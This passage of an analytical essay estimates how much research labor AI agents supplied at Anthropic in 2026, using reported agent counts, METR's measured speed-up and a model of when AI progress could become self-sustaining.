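In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the few direct counts of AI labor. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is close to the 29,000 AI researcher-equivalents that, by the earlier calculation, a field of 10,000 effective researchers needs to double wheat's rate of progress for a decade. But an agent is not a researcher-equivalent, and several other findings suggest that these agents did much less work than the same number of researcher-equivalents would.

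Anthropic rated its research work on a scale from 0, no AI involvement, to 5, where AI identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the result without human involvement. Mint reports that 26% of the work had reached level 4 and none had reached level 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The agents also spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which reports on an Anthropic study of its own workforce. If that share applies to all 30,000 agents, about 6,000 are working at any moment. Because they run day and night, those 6,000 work as many hours as 26,000 people. If they worked at the same speed as people and a tenth of their output were usable, they would do the work of about 2,600 researchers, before subtracting the time people spend supervising them.

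Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents working interactively with employees put in six times as many hours as the employees did. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half of their working week. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. If so, starting more agents would add little, much as extra researchers add little when equipment is fixed.

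How much faster research goes is a better measure of the contribution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

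The equation gives a rough idea of how much research input that takes. If research input has to triple every year to hold the pace of AI research, as it does when r and λ are 1, a year at double the pace takes 2 × 3^2, or 18, times the original input. Anthropic's research input would then have ended the year about six times as high as the usual tripling would have made it. If AI research did not get harder at all, twice the normal level would be enough. For every 1,000 effective researchers the company would otherwise have had, the speed-up therefore corresponds to about 1,000 to 5,000 more, most of them AI. The true figure could be higher, because benchmark scores also depend on training compute, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

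In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model gave a more favorable estimate, putting their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence and was also concerned that the benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine most of the basis for these conclusions.

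All of these agents were working at an AI company, mostly on AI. No comparable count seems to exist for crop breeding or chip design.

### When a field produces its own labor

AI research is the one field in which progress directly increases the supply of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware. In their model, this happens when

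r × (rise in research input per index point) × (index points per 2.7-fold rise in efficiency) > 1

With r set to 1 and the last term at about 6.5, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research input by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, they calculate the productivity gain per point from recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

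The condition holds if AI research can supply its own h. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that alone raises the index by about 7 points a year. At 9% per point, this adds about 62% a year to research input, but keeping the pace steady requires 110%. Better algorithms would therefore provide a little over half of the required growth, and people and hardware would have to provide the rest.

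This also explains how Anthropic's progress could double in speed without being self-sustaining. The company was adding hardware during that year, whereas the condition concerns what would happen if every outside input stopped growing.

Both the 15% and the 9% are uncertain. The 15% threshold depends on r, which could be anywhere from 0.37 to 3.3 given the published growth rates. Each index point would have to add 42% if r is 0.37, but 5% if r is 3.3. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research input triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% would be enough.

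However, Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies to people's work, which is only part of research input. If salaries are a third of research costs, the same gain raises research input by only about 3% per point, which is too little even at an r of 3.3.

The return per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past two years may understate the effect of the next few points. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

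Even then, the faster progress could be brief. If AI can improve only one of two procedures that a training run needs, the other accounts for more of the total cost as the first gets cheaper, and overall progress slows again. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

For other fields, an acceleration would raise G and shorten the delay between one field and the next if the new labor can do those fields' work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up first in narrow abilities, such as coding and optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the result within minutes. The supply of AI labor for improving software could then grow very quickly while the supply useful for corn breeding grew much more slowly.
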